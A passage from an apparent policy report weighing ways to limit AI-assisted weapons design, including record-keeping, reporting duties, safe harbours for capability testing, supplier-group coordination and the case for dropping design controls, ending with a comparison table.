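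Physical controls still do all four jobs to some degree, whichever model produced the design. In Cases B, C and D, a builder who needs a foreign machine or material has to find a seller, who may need a licence. In Case A, the citizen buys at home, so only domestic laws on explosives, weapons and launches apply. Physical controls would weaken if agents became good enough to help a country make its own machine tools and propellants, though the country would also need factories and years of practice.

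### Records, reports and a safe harbour

Banks must keep records of their customers and report suspicious payments, and the law protects them from being sued for reporting. AI providers could have similar duties, but no published proposal appears to combine record-keeping, reporting and legal protection for weapons work. The closest is *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025), which deals with testing.

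They worry that export law discourages companies from finding out what their models can do. To test whether its model could help make a biological weapon, a company needs specialists, and many of the best are foreign. If a Canadian tester in San Francisco reads a controlled answer, the company may have made a deemed export. A licence can take a month or more, but companies usually want to finish testing within weeks. The EAR let companies share much of this biological technology with nationals of allied countries without a licence, but the ITAR require approval for almost every foreign tester, and the usual exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia leave out biological agents. Even an American tester might worry that drawing weapons advice out of a model counts as assisting weapons design. Bloomfield and colleagues think it should not, but BIS has given no assurance.

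They ask both departments for clear guidance, quick decisions and a safe harbour, meaning an exception for approved organisations that meet set conditions. The conditions might include screening staff, using only testers from low-risk countries, keeping records for the government and accepting regular audits. In October 2025, OpenAI similarly asked the White House for general authorisations to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Neither proposal covers missiles, where the case for an exception may be stronger because the leading AI companies have published no comparable tests.

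A safe harbour could also make companies careless. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the risk of liability for a controlled answer gives a company a reason to test its model, so they want officials to make testing easier and strengthen that incentive. Officials could do both by protecting a company from penalties for an occasional controlled answer only if it had tested for that kind of answer and kept its logs.

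Their plan does not require companies to report suspicious users. Some newer laws come close. The table of AI rules in Graylin and Rosenwasser lists incident reporting in California and Illinois laws and in the European Union's AI Act, but a customer designing a missile part would probably not count as an incident if nothing went wrong.

A reporting duty would have to be narrow. American financial firms already file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, and investigators read only a fraction closely. If the provider in the earlier illustration reported all 50,000 requests its filter stopped each day, it alone would send the government about 18 million reports a year. A workable rule would apply only after a trained person had looked at the whole account and found sustained work on a listed weapon. American law on child abuse images offers a precedent. Online services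 must report the images they find, but they have no duty to search for them. If the law required providers to search everyone's questions, defendants would argue that the company had searched theirs on the government's behalf without a warrant.

These duties would mostly help detect misuse, and the records would help prosecutors afterwards. They could cover Case A as well as Case B if Congress based them on something other than export law, because the citizen at home in Case A has exported nothing. In Case C they would cover a company that runs an open-weight model for customers and receives their questions as text, but not anyone who rents a bare server. They would not apply to a provider in Case D. Many honest engineers would dislike the arrangement, and some would switch to a model that kept no records.

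### What the supplier groups say about AI

A foreign provider becomes subject to controls only if its own government acts, so Case D depends on international agreement. The existing groups have made little progress towards one.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's members met in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025. The resulting *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) covers parachutes, seabed surveying equipment and much else, but does not mention AI. It reports that the members updated their guidelines on companies' internal compliance programmes, and that their experts kept up informal contacts with the MTCR on control lists. The next plenary was due in December 2026.

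The Australia Group (2026), which coordinates controls on chemical and biological materials among 42 countries and the European Union, went a little further. According to the chair's statement on its Paris meeting, members discussed AI and "noted both its benefits and risks". The chair also stressed the importance of effective controls on intangible transfers. The statement is dated 12 June 2026, the day Lutnick ordered Anthropic to apply for a licence. The MTCR, the regime closest to missile designs, appears to have published nothing about AI.

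Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement and the MTCR, where any member can block a decision. It does not belong to the Australia Group, which partly explains why the group could name Russia among the countries whose weapons activities concerned it. The Australia Group is therefore the easiest place to try out common rules on AI, although its lists do not cover missiles.

Modest agreements among members of these groups could help. Members could agree on whether a model's answer counts as an export and whether the provider is the exporter, so that a company with users in 40 countries would not have to follow 40 different interpretations. They already tell one another about refused licences, and they could do the same with accounts that providers have closed for weapons work. Each member would still decide how to enforce the rules.

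An agreement among members would leave out China, which belongs to none of these three groups and is home to the strongest open-weight developers. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe a Chinese system in which companies must pass a security assessment and register a model before offering it to the public, and more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025. Chinese rules also hold the provider responsible for what its model produces. Beijing could use these powers to require models to refuse requests for missile designs, but it would have no more control than anyone else over a model that people had already downloaded.

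In its November rule on rented chips, BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the American export control system. Such threats may work on a country that wants American chips. They would be harder to apply to AI answers, because officials would first have to show that a foreign provider had given out a controlled design.

### The case for dropping design controls

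If designs are going to spread anyway, governments could stop controlling them. They would still restrict dangerous materials and punish people who build or use illegal weapons, and they would spend the money saved on defences. Few people argue for all of this, but several argue for parts of it.

The harm done by trying to deny access has the most evidence. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order against Anthropic taught foreign customers that they could lose access to American AI overnight. They note that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 model the next day and advertised borderless access. Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. They add that foreign-born people make up as much as 70% of technical staff at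 leading American laboratories, so a ban on foreign nationals shuts out many of the engineers who build the models.

The case for relying on defence is based partly on Sytsma's work and partly on changes in missile policy. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* argues that supplying more capable American missiles and drones to selected partners should be seen as "part of the solution". On that view, a government protects itself better by arming its partners than by trying to keep missile technology scarce.

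Several of these arguments are weaker than they seem. No company trains a model overnight, so the order gave Z.ai good publicity at most. The growth on OpenRouter came almost entirely before June 2026, and a large difference in price is enough to explain much of it. Graylin and Rosenwasser blame earlier chip restrictions for pushing Chinese developers to build cheaper models, which is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from that of ordinary competition. They object to blocking whole models and want the United States to regulate AI more at home. Their argument doesn't require the country to allow sales of missile drawings.

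If the controls were dropped, an American contractor could lawfully sell unclassified drawings of a current missile to any foreign buyer not subject to sanctions, because selling a drawing is neither an attempt nor a conspiracy to commit violence. Most of the valuable designs are still in contractors' files, where the controls work fairly well, and agents cannot yet reproduce them to a standard that an engineer would trust. Criminal law also takes effect late, and American police have no power over a builder in another country.

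Sytsma's framework does not support repeal either, since it treats export controls as a way to gain time for defences. Dropping the controls makes sense only where that time has already run out, as it has for printed guns and small drones. A provider that blocks questions about those weapons inconveniences hobbyists and delays nobody else. Officials could end the duty to block such questions and put the effort into controls on engines and guided missiles.

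The table rates the proposals assuming agents are as capable as they were in late 2026, when an engineer still had to check their designs. The ratings are judgements, and most of the ratings for delay would fall if agents improved.

| Proposal | Deny | Delay | Reveal | Punish | Where it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list of dangerous designs | Little | Months | Some, if providers keep logs | Yes, careless providers | Case B, and A in practice |
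| End-use and US-person rules | Named customers only | Little | Some, through red flags | Yes, where knowledge is provable | Case B; C and D if an American helps |
| Licences for models or weights | Strongly, but harmless users too | Months | Little | Yes | Case B |
| Control of physical inputs | Partly, for advanced weapons | Possibly years | Yes | Yes | Cases B, C and D, if the builder imports |
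| Records, reports and safe harbour | Little | Little | Yes | Yes, with better evidence | Cases A and B; C if a company runs the model |
| Coordination among governments | Only through members' own rules | More, with fewer alternative suppliers | Yes, through shared refusals | Only through members' own laws | Case D, if the provider's government joins |
| No design controls | No | No | No | Only for making or using weapons | Case A, and builders whom police can reach |
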